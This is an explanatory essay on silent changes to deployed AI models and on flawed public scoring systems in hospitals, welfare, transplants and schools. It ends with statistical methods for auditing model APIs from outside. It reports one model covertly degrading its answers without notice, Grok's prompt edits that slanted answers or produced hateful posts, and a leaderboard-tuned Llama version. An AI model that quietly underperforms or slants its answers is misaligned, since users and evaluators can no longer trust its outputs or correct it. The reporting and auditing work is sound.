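People began reacting within hours of the release. Ready was among those who drew attention to the passage, in *Claude Fable5 is allowed to sabotage your app if youre a competitor*, and Goldman (2026) collected responses from across the field in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's, which would advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, warned that the limits would also weaken help with the AI side of medical research. Both objections would apply even if users could see the limits. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos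 5*, thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from building frontier models with Fable 5, but that hiding the limits was a serious mistake.

The objection to secrecy was that users could no longer interpret a bad answer. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned". To find out whether the limit applies, an honest customer needs as many graded attempts as an attacker does, and has no unrestricted copy of Fable 5 to compare against.

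For most people the limit would have explained very few bad answers. Suppose it affects one in 100 of a safety researcher's requests, with the same success rates of 70 percent without the limit and 50 percent under it. Then 29.7 percent of all requests fail for ordinary reasons and 0.5 percent fail under the limit, so the limit applies to fewer than 2 percent of the failures, but the researcher can't tell which ones. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes conversations with many friends in safety research, almost none of whom could determine whether their work would trigger the limits. They were very reluctant to use the model, so the policy could slow down people whose requests it never affected.

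Secrecy also prevents users from reporting mistakes. The day after the launch, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the visible biology safeguard handed the question to Opus 4.8. By the time the article came out, the same question got a normal answer. If the safeguard had quietly made the answer worse, the writer would have had nothing definite to report. With a hidden safeguard, the range of affected requests could also grow without outsiders noticing.

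Invisible limits can also mislead evaluators. Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent on a version of Terminal-Bench, while Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 88 percent. Anthropic's system card reports that a visible safeguard handed the rest of the task to Opus 4.8 in 20.9 percent of Fable 5's attempts, so readers can see a likely reason for the gap. On a test of training infrastructure, an invisible limit would have lowered the score in the same way, and an outside evaluator would have concluded that the model was less capable than it is. For a regulator who wants to know how much a model can speed up AI research, underestimating its abilities is worse than overestimating them.

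### The apology and the visible fallback

Late on June 10, the day after the release, Anthropic apologised, saying it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and announced that it would make the limits visible. According to the revised system card, a flagged request in Claude's own apps now goes to the latest Opus model, and the user sees which model answered. Through the API, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a reason.

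The restriction stayed in place, so the reversal addressed the objection to secrecy but not Howard's. It also had a drawback that Anthropic's original argument predicted. The company told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. One reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* soon encountered the new fallback while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The reader thought its work was good and would have missed the switch without the notice. This is only one person's experience, but it suggests that people can miss the replacement of a whole model, which is a much larger change than a steering vector.

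Neither the announcement nor the revised description of the safeguards gives the number of requests that Anthropic weakened before the switch. Customers who used Fable 5 for such work in its first days therefore don't know which results to recheck.

### Three changes to Grok's instructions

Anthropic made its decision as a company, but it is less clear who decided to change Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users got Grok 3 to display its system prompt and found an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, wrote on X that an employee had made the change without asking anyone and the company had reversed it once users pointed it out.

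The instruction slanted answers by omission. Someone who asked Grok who spreads misinformation could get a fluent answer with real sources and no sign that Grok had ignored others. Users discovered the edit by reading the prompt, which xAI had not tried to protect.

The next change was obvious. On May 14, 2025, Grok's account on X began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects, including baseball. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, instructing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's usual review. xAI didn't name the person, but it promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from editing them without review, and have staff monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

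People noticed because Grok raised the subject in almost any conversation. If it had followed the instruction only when asked about South Africa, many readers would probably have taken the reply for its ordinary answer.

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised on July 12 and said an update to code outside the language model had accidentally restored old instructions for about 16 hours. Its engineers used ablations to find the lines responsible, which included instructions to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Although xAI called the update an error, someone had originally written those lines on purpose.

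Because of the promise xAI made in May, outsiders could also see a different edit to Grok's published prompt. Shortly before the incident, xAI had added a line instructing Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them. The company deleted the line on July 8. Many observers blamed that line for the remarks, but xAI blamed the old instructions. Outsiders can't check xAI's explanation because the published prompt, as with Claude's apps, may not be everything the model receives. They also have only xAI's word that the first two changes were unauthorised and the third was a mistake.

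### Vague notices about GPT-5.6

Companies sometimes announce that they have changed a model without explaining how. In a July 12, 2026 post copied by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI wrote that changes to GPT-5.6 Sol would make it "more efficient across the board" and use less of subscribers' allowances. Sottiaux doesn't mention reasoning effort, so the post doesn't confirm reports that OpenAI temporarily reduced it. Faster software would also make a model more efficient, with much less risk to its answers.

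Paying users in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, believed that ChatGPT was sending their questions to a smaller model. One cited a field in the technical data that named GPT-5.5 mini. Someone replied on behalf of "our team" that account activity could lead to temporary limits on some models, even for paid subscribers. If OpenAI's staff wrote the reply, the company does restrict some accounts this way, but the reply doesn't show what happened to these users.

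Another participant suggested running the same benchmark in Codex twice, once on a subscription and once through the API. A difference in scores would be worth investigating, but it wouldn't prove that OpenAI had swapped the model, because the two routes might use different effort settings.

### A special version of Llama 4 for the leaderboard

Meta's case is unusual because the altered model went to evaluators rather than the public. LMArena is a website that rates models by showing visitors answers from two anonymous models and having them vote for the better one. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417, the second highest on the site's leaderboard. Meta disclosed in the small print that the rating belonged to an experimental version it had optimised for conversation.

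People who downloaded the public version noticed that it wrote differently from the one on LMArena, which gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. The site published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge for themselves, and changed its rules. It then tested the public version, which ranked around 32nd.

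The votes measured approval rather than accuracy. The experimental version may have been pleasant to chat with, and its rating may have been right for that version. The mistake was to treat that rating as evidence about the model people could actually use.

Choosing the highest-rated of many versions can inflate a rating even without special tuning. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on LMArena before the release. If all 27 were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. Collecting new votes for the chosen version removes this bias, but it doesn't help if the company releases a different version.

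### How outsiders found out

In the confirmed cases, no outsider detected a small drop in quality by measuring it. People read about Fable 5's limits in a document and found Grok's February instruction in its prompt. Grok's later behaviour was grotesque enough for anyone to notice. People could compare the downloaded version of Llama 4 with the one on the website, which is impossible when a model runs only on its owner's servers.

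Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed what they were doing, but in places where few users would look. Even a careful reader of page 13 of Anthropic's disclosure would have learned only that Fable 5 sometimes held back, and could not have told whether it was doing so in a particular conversation.

Like the published post-mortems, the known cases are a poor sample, so they can't show how common deliberate silent changes are. Suppose companies make 10 blatant changes and 100 subtle ones, and outsiders discover 80 percent of the blatant changes and 2 percent of the subtle ones. The public then knows of eight blatant changes and two subtle ones. Blatant changes are 80 percent of the known cases but only about 9 percent of all cases.

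Fable 5's limits were subtle, and the public knows about them mainly because Anthropic described them. The backlash gave Anthropic a reason to tell users when a limit applies, but it may also have discouraged other developers from disclosing such limits in their system cards. A card that mentions no hidden limits is therefore weak evidence that there are none. Anthropic has promised that users will see the fallback every time, but a user who sees no notice still has to take Anthropic's word that Fable 5 answered at full capability.

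## Investigations of scoring systems in medicine, welfare and schools

Unlike Fable 5's users, people investigating several scoring systems in hospitals, welfare offices and schools could get internal records through research agreements, lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests. In most cases, they could trace the harm to a particular choice or mistake, such as a training target, a time limit or a missing diagnosis.

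### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many American hospitals offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software that scores patients to decide who needs one most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these scores at a large academic hospital. It compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015 with their medical records and costs. The hospital automatically put patients forward for a place if they scored above the 97th percentile.

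At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The model did not use race as an input. The developer had trained it to predict each patient's cost in the coming year, as a proxy for how much care they would need. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that this gap reflects barriers such as transport and work, as well as distrust and discrimination in medicine. A model that predicts cost correctly will therefore rank Black patients too low on need.

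In a hypothetical example, groups A and B are equally ill, but each condition leads to $2,000 of care a year in group A and $1,500 in group B.

| Conditions | Patients in each group | Cost per patient, group A | Cost per patient, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| 5 | 50 | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| 6 | 20 | $12,000 | $9,000 |

If the hospital helps everyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000, all 170 patients in group A qualify but only 20 in group B do. Group B gets 11 percent of the 190 places, whereas each group would get half if the hospital filled them by number of conditions. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would find no errors.

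The real score passed that check almost as well. Among patients with a median score, costs the following year averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity test as a target.

To estimate the harm, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. The share of Black patients among those flagged for extra help rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This is the study's best-known result, but it doesn't predict what a better model would do, because the simulation used illnesses recorded in the year the score was supposed to predict and swapped patients in only one direction.

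A second experiment gives a more practical estimate. The researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race, and changed only the target. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0 percent when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The highest-risk group accounted for 16.5 percent of all costs when the target was total cost and 12.1 percent when it was chronic conditions. Switching from total cost to chronic conditions therefore made the model moderately worse at finding expensive patients but nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group.

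Doctors made the final decision about who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the finding comes from one algorithm at one medical centre. The developer's own check largely answers the concern about relying on a single centre. The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and found that, at the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The developer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess to 7,758.

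### A five-year limit in the liver score

A time limit can also turn a reasonable goal into a poor proxy. Since March 20, 2018, the United Kingdom has used a score to decide which patient is offered a liver from a donor who has died of brain death. NHS Blood and Transplant, the authority that runs the scheme, calls it the Transplant Benefit Score and defines it as

TBS = (expected survival over five years with this liver) − (expected survival over five years on the waiting list)

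The score does not count anything that happens after five years. For example, a 30-year-old might live 4 years without a transplant and 30 with one, while a 65-year-old might live 1 year without and 12 with. The transplant would give the younger patient 26 more years and the older patient 11. Under the five-year limit, the younger patient's benefit is 5 − 4 = 1 year and the older patient's is 5 − 1 = 4, so the older patient comes first. A ten-year limit would still favour the older patient, by 9 years to 6. The younger patient would come first only if the limit exceeded 15 years.

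Researchers found a similar pattern when they applied the score's survival predictions to data from 1,808 patients at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh. The median benefit was 1,317 days for patients aged 60 or over and 706 days for those aged 25 to 49, although standard measures of disease severity were about the same in both groups. Older patients could score high enough to expect an offer even when they were too well to meet the usual minimum for joining the list, whereas many younger patients had to be severely ill to score that high.

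The limit explains only part of this gap. With survival capped at five years, the predictions for patients who received a transplant were almost the same, 1,599 days for older patients and 1,573 for younger ones, so the calculation left out any extra decades that younger patients might gain. The rest comes from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 263 days for older patients and 861 for younger ones. If older patients do die that much sooner at the same severity, giving them priority saves lives. But the researchers warned that biases in the waiting-list data might have made these predictions inaccurate.

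According to agediscrimination.info, younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. Waiting times alone are weak evidence of unfairness, since people who will die sooner should usually go first. The Edinburgh comparison is stronger because it also measured how ill the patients were. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, go further, suggesting that some younger patients seem unable to get a transplant however ill they are. The Edinburgh medians show a large disadvantage but can't establish that any patient had no chance of a transplant.

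NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it has to make hard choices and uses the score to save as many lives as possible. Deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years, and survival after transplants did not get worse. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient groups, accepts that fewer people have died while waiting. One argument for the short horizon is that someone who can survive four years on the list may be offered another liver, while someone with one year left may not.

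The patient groups object that the five-year limit underestimates the benefit for younger people, and that some groups of patients wait much longer than others. They asked the authority to look beyond five years now that it has more data, and to consider quality of life during the wait. One patient, who had a transplant at 27, had planned suicide after a couple of years on the list. The groups also asked for peer review of the calculation, because patients can't tell how much weight each fact about them carries.

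The authority has already found some problems itself. According to PSC Support, it adjusted the score after monitoring revealed an unintended effect on patients with liver cancer. Its statisticians also got "unexpected results" when they tried to update the model with newer data, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*. This led them to examine which registration year the model used as its baseline, and in 2021 the advisory group agreed to replace the earliest year with the latest group, 2013 to 2016. Patients would have had no reason to suspect that this setting existed. A formal review of the scheme took place in 2025, and late that year NHS Blood and Transplant was still evaluating the changes that might follow.

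### Faulty copies of a care formula

The software for the hospital and liver scores worked as its designers intended, but in Arkansas part of the harm came from the way a vendor had coded someone else's formula.

The state pays for aides who help about 8,000 elderly or disabled people with tasks such as bathing and dressing. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person got. In 2016 the state switched to a formula from interRAI, an international group of health researchers. The formula sorted people into categories using about 60 answers from an assessment. For some people, scoring a 3 instead of a 4 on a single item meant dozens fewer hours of help a month.

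Many people's hours fell sharply, and Legal Aid of Arkansas sued. The lawsuit revealed that the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced the hours of hundreds of people (The Markup, 2020). In court, a lawyer asked Brant Fries, a designer of the interRAI tools, to work out the category of a plaintiff, Ethel Jacobs, from her assessment. After a break, the state's lawyer admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation for her.

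The vendor accepted that the cerebral palsy problem was its own coding error. The diabetes problem arose because the vendor had installed a version of the formula, also used in New York, that ignored diabetes. Fries later estimated that this had disadvantaged about 19 percent of beneficiaries, but he denied that it was an error. He thought the version that counted diabetes was only a slightly better match for Arkansas. Someone checking the software would therefore have needed to know which version the state meant to use.

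Appeals didn't reveal either fault. By one point, 196 people had appealed and nine had won, mostly on procedural grounds. According to the Associated Press (2018), the state judge who stopped the formula in May 2018 did so because the state had not given adequate public notice before adopting it, not because of either fault.

A similar dispute arose in Nebraska in 2026, again over an interRAI assessment. In *Mental health professionals highlight errors in Nebraska assessment for developmentally disabled*, Bamer (2026) describes how Carol Salber and Tori Sorensen, who work in mental health and have children in the programme, told a state committee on September 9 that they had found seven errors in how the state calculates support. Sorensen said officials had made several typos when copying the chart that assigns people to funding tiers. In one example, a person would get nearly $68,000 too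 much while another would lose the same amount.

The state hasn't confirmed these errors. It promised to review them, and said that anyone whose tier falls gets an automatic second review. It refused to pause the cuts while outside contractors examine the system, and doesn't expect their report until spring 2027. Salber and Sorensen reported that 17 percent of continuing participants had dropped at least one tier under the new system. That figure covers cuts for any reason, so it is little guide to how many people the typos affected. The National Health Law Program's *Bessey v. Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services* summarises a separate lawsuit that challenges the use of the assessment to cut home care.

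### A correction that reversed a bias

Amsterdam's welfare department tested its model for bias before using it, and still got an unexpected result. The model, Smart Check, scored welfare applications for signs of errors that deserved investigation. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

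Amsterdam wanted the same share of applicants in each group to be wrongly flagged for investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that, in a trial with no consequences for applicants, the first model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones.

To correct this, the city reweighted the training data. In a simplified example, investigators had found 60 of 100 past non-Western cases and 40 of 100 past Western cases worth investigating. To make both groups look like 50 out of 100, each of the 60 counts as 0.83 of a case (50/60) and each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases (50/40). Among the cases not found worth investigating, each non-Western case counts as 1.25 and each Western case as 0.83. The reweighted data gives the model less basis for associating facts that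 are common among non-Western applicants with errors.

In the trial data, this removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. From June to August 2023, the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, whereas the first model had wrongly flagged men more often. It sent more people to investigators than before and was hardly any better at finding real errors. The city stopped the pilot in November.

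Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The applicants in the pilot may have differed from those in the earlier data, and investigators' judgments about what deserved investigation were partly subjective. Some of the change could also be due to chance, depending on how many people the model wrongly flagged. If the pilot had 800 men and 800 women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a rate 22 percent higher for women would mean it wrongly flagged about 98 women. A gap that large would arise by chance about 15 percent of the time. If the model instead wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, the gap would arise by chance less than 4 percent of the time.

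The choice of fairness measure also affected which group appeared to be at a disadvantage. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |

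The third row is the product of the first two. If the city makes the third row equal while still flagging non-Dutch applicants more often, the second row must be unequal, and a flag on a Dutch applicant will more often be wrong. This happened after the reweighting, when the gap in the second row grew. The reweighting also widened a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not looked at.

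After stopping the pilot, the city went back to its caseworkers, but the process was still biased. The city's own analysis found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

### Teacher scores that nobody could recalculate

In Houston, the main problem was that nobody could tell whether teachers' scores contained mistakes. From the 2011–12 school year, the school district rated teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results improved compared with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with secret software. The district aimed to get rid of at least 85 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, meaning those who scored below −2.00.

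That score was the teacher's estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. An expert for the teachers saw no meaningful difference between −2.01 and −1.99, but the two scores fell into different categories.

The teachers' union sued. According to the judge's opinion, *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (Smith, 2017), the district admitted that it did not check the scores it received and that teachers could not reproduce their own. Teachers got a general description of the method and a list of the pupils linked to them, but not the software or the test data for all the other pupils in the comparison. The union's expert saw much more of the code than a teacher could, but also failed to reproduce the scores.

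A teacher who found a mistake could not get it corrected promptly. The district explained that it would have to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, with "the potential to change all other teachers' reports". When scores are relative, one teacher's result can affect everyone else's. Suppose 100 teachers are compared with their own average, and a clerk enters one teacher's result as 40 points instead of 10. The average rises by 0.3, so every other teacher's estimated effect falls by 0.3. With a standard error of 1, a teacher at −1.8 drops to −2.1 and becomes "ineffective" because of an error in a colleague's record. Houston's comparison covered the whole state, so a single mistake would normally have moved other scores much less, though even a hundredth of a point could change the rating of a teacher near the cutoff.

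Smith let the teachers' main claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check scores that could lead to their dismissal. He rejected their other claims, including that the scores were irrational, because the law allows governments to use blunt tools. He didn't find that any teacher's score was wrong. Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*, reports that the two sides settled that October, so no trial tested the calculations.

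### What queries alone could have found

The people these systems scored usually saw only their own result and could not submit other inputs to see what changed. The last column of the table is for a hypothetical outsider who could submit any inputs.

| System | People affected | Duration | What exposed the problem | Could black-box queries have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital risk score | Black patients whose scores understated their needs | At least 2013–2015; still in use in 2019 | Scores, medical records, costs and the training target | Only with real patients' medical records |
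| Liver score | Younger adults with chronic liver disease | From March 2018; changes still under evaluation in late 2025 | The score's definition and patient data | Yes for the age pattern, no for whether it was justified |
| Arkansas care hours | Hundreds of people | From 2016 until at least the trial | Evidence in the lawsuit | Yes, with a correct version for comparison |
| Nebraska funding tiers | Unknown; errors unconfirmed | Since 2025, if confirmed | Parents' review of the state's chart | Probably, with the correct chart |
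| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Wrongly flagged people among nearly 1,600 applicants | Three months | Code, model versions and results by group | No |
| Houston teacher scores | Teachers with test-based scores | Four school years, 2011–2015 | The district's admissions and the failed attempt to reproduce the scores | Not without the data and a correct calculation to compare |

Arkansas is the clearest example of where queries would have helped. An auditor could have entered the same assessment twice, once with diabetes and once without, and seen that the hours didn't change. Jacobs's assessment would have worked as a check query, with Fries's formula as the reference.

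The same method would have missed the bias in the hospital score. The model never received patients' race, so two patients with identical insurance records would get the same score whatever their race. To find the bias, an auditor needed to know how ill the patients were. The sample may not need to be large. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applied a newer detection method to data from the same problem and distinguished the biased target from better ones with 1,024 patient records. That method needs several candidate targets for each patient, which the owner of a score may not share.

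Access to the code would not have been enough either. Amsterdam chose a relatively readable type of model and gave journalists several versions of it, but bias in the live pilot showed up only in the results of investigations. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of manipulation, but the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier analysis.

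### How common such faults are

These cases were not chosen at random. Lawyers went to Arkansas because people complained, and Obermeyer and colleagues had a hospital willing to share its data. Agencies that are open about their systems also attract more attention. Amsterdam released its files immediately, while Lighthouse Reports had fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere. Rotterdam told the journalists it had never run code to test whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency said it had never done a bias audit. A list of known faults will therefore leave out many systems that nobody has checked.

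To estimate how common faults are, someone would have to draw systems at random from a complete list and inspect each one the same way, including those nobody had complained about. Even if inspectors found no serious faults in 30 randomly chosen systems, the true rate could still be as high as about 10 percent.

It is easier to find out how common a design choice is. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a Society of Actuaries evaluation that judged the ten most widely used health-risk algorithms by how well they predicted cost. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The same proxy was therefore widely used, but the size of the bias in the other nine products would depend on their data, cutoffs and the patients they scored.

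## Monitoring deployed services from outside

The people who investigated the hospital, welfare and school scores mostly worked from records of past decisions. Outsiders can also test a service while it runs, as customers do to find out whether it has changed since they last checked. Customers who rent a published model from another company may also want to know whether the company is really running that model.

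### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In mid-2023 many users were convinced that GPT-4 was getting worse, and OpenAI denied it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June versions the same tasks, including saying whether a number was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6 percent of 500 primes in March and 2.4 percent in June.

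The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* points out that the right answer was "yes" for all 500 numbers. In its further test on 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version "composite". Both versions seemed to be guessing, and their usual guess changed between March and June.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites, drawn at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. Accuracy on the enlarged set still fell, from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, and the June version called about 99 percent of all the numbers composite. The March score isn't evidence that the model could test for primes, because checking only the last digit would score about as well. About 67 percent of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. Calling those composite and everything else prime gets all the primes and 67 percent of the composites right, or about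 84 percent overall. The March version may have reasoned in some other way. This shortcut didn't work on the composites in the essay's test, which had no factor below 30.

The model's behaviour had clearly changed. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the June version mostly skipped it, so its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. On another task requiring many small calculations, accuracy fell from 83.6 to 35.2 percent, again with the steps missing. The essay distinguishes capability, what a model can do, from behaviour, what it does in response to a given prompt. A model can keep an ability but stop showing it when given an old prompt.

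The June version also did worse at writing programs, partly because it put extra text around the code and the test checked only whether the reply would run unedited. The code itself may have been just as good, but an operator's product would still have broken if it ran the replies directly. OpenAI offered the two versions as separate snapshots, so the study compared two releases and didn't detect an unannounced change.

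### Comparing two sets of replies

Several companies sell access to Meta's Llama models, whose parameters anyone can download. These providers can save money by quantising a model, which means storing its parameters with fewer digits. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for this that needs only the text of a model's replies. The auditor runs the published model, sends the same prompts to it and to the provider, and compares several replies from each.

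For any two replies to the same prompt, let k be the share of positions at which they have the same character. The distance between the two sources is

MMD = (average k within the published model's replies) + (average k within the provider's replies) − 2 × (average k between the two)

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. If the averages are 0.12, 0.14 and 0.11, the distance is 0.12 + 0.14 − 2 × 0.11 = 0.04. To see whether chance could produce a distance this large, the auditor repeatedly draws two sets of replies from the published model alone and computes the distance between them.

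With an average of ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against models that the researchers had quantised or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern that identifies their text). It also detected light fine-tuning on code, although the test prompts were snippets of Wikipedia. It was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit versions of a model.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a single model offered by a single provider. Eleven differed from the versions Meta published: all four from Perplexity, three of four from Amazon Bedrock, two from Groq, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Together.ai passed every test, and Gao and colleagues disclose that their co-author Liang is one of the company's founders.

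A failed test doesn't mean that the provider's model is worse. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its replies were also less varied than Meta's, and a lower temperature could have that effect without any change to the parameters. On coding problems, the distance between two sources explained only 39 percent of the variation in the gap between their accuracies.

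### Where a reply ranks

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one reply per prompt from the provider. The auditor draws 100 more replies to the same prompt from a trusted local copy of the model, then scores all 101 by where their tokens fall in the local copy's ranking of likely next tokens. These scores determine the provider's rank relative to the 100 local replies. If both sides run the same model, every rank is equally likely, so over 100 prompts about ten of the provider's replies should fall in each tenth of the range. Ranks clustered at one end suggest a different model. The auditor measures how uneven the ranks are with the Cramér–von Mises test, a standard statistical test.

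The researchers replaced anywhere from none to all of a model's replies with those of a quantised version, and averaged the test's power over that range. Against 4-bit versions, the average was 0.39 for Gemma, 0.64 for Llama and 0.59 for Mistral. Against 8-bit versions, it was 0.13 for Llama and 0.05 for Gemma and Mistral. The test's false alarm rate is also 5 percent, so it could not detect 8-bit compression in those two models. The MMD test did little better.

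Failing to detect 8-bit compression may not matter much to a customer who cares only about overall accuracy. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent on a broad knowledge test at full precision and 77.8 percent in an 8-bit format.

Tests can also detect trivial differences. When Zhu and colleagues checked Hugging Face's service for Mistral, the MMD test found a difference in every trial. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the test found a difference in 21 percent of trials. The rank test, which doesn't compare characters, had found a difference in 19 percent.

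Simpler checks do worse. Cai and colleagues asked models to identify themselves, but the models gave at most a family name and a developer, and a system prompt could usually make them claim another identity. Programs trained to recognise a model's style could not tell quantised versions from originals any better than guessing. Comparing replies word for word at temperature zero also failed, because rounding and differences in software prevented exact matches. Even the MMD test had almost no power to detect quantisation when only 20 percent of replies came from a quantised model. Anthropic's routing error in 2025 affected a smaller share even in its worst hour.

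*DiFR* (2025) explains how some tests avoid part of this noise by using a shared random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in sampling. The auditor can then compare individual tokens instead of whole distributions, but still needs a trusted copy of the model. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has one for GPT-6 or Claude.

Customers of such models can compare a service's current outputs with its earlier ones. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) did this using features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary, measured over thousands of generated reviews, news stories and tweets. The features distinguished five OpenAI models, but these were separate models rather than one model before and after a small edit.

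### One letter, every hour

Log probabilities reveal small edits much more cheaply than text does. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a service the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. These numbers fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so the auditor takes N readings in each of two periods and averages them for each token. The test statistic is the average gap:

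S = (1/n) × Σ |average logprob of token i in period 1 − average logprob of token i in period 2|, summing over all n tokens seen

If a token is missing from one of the readings, the auditor fills in the lowest log probability in that reading, since the true value can't be higher.

Suppose we measure the log probabilities of two tokens three times in March and three times in June. The first token's readings are −0.48, −0.50 and −0.52 in March, and −0.58, −0.60 and −0.62 in June, so its average falls by 0.10. The second token's average rises from −1.20 to −1.00, with equally small fluctuations. Then S = (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.15.

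A permutation test shows whether an S of 0.15 is more than chance would produce. The auditor pools all six readings, splits them at random into two groups of three, and recomputes S. If nothing changed between March and June, the real split is no more likely than any other to give a high S. There are 20 ways to split the readings, and only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped give a value as high as 0.15. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold even though the shift is obvious. With ten readings in each period there are 184,756 splits, so the same shift would be very strong evidence of a change.

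The researchers compared their method with two others on 290 altered versions of five open models. Some of these versions were fine-tuned on a single example. AUC, the detection score in the table, is the chance that a test gives a higher value to an altered model than to an unaltered one. Guessing gives 0.5. The costs are for one reading an hour at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
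|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| MMD test on text | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

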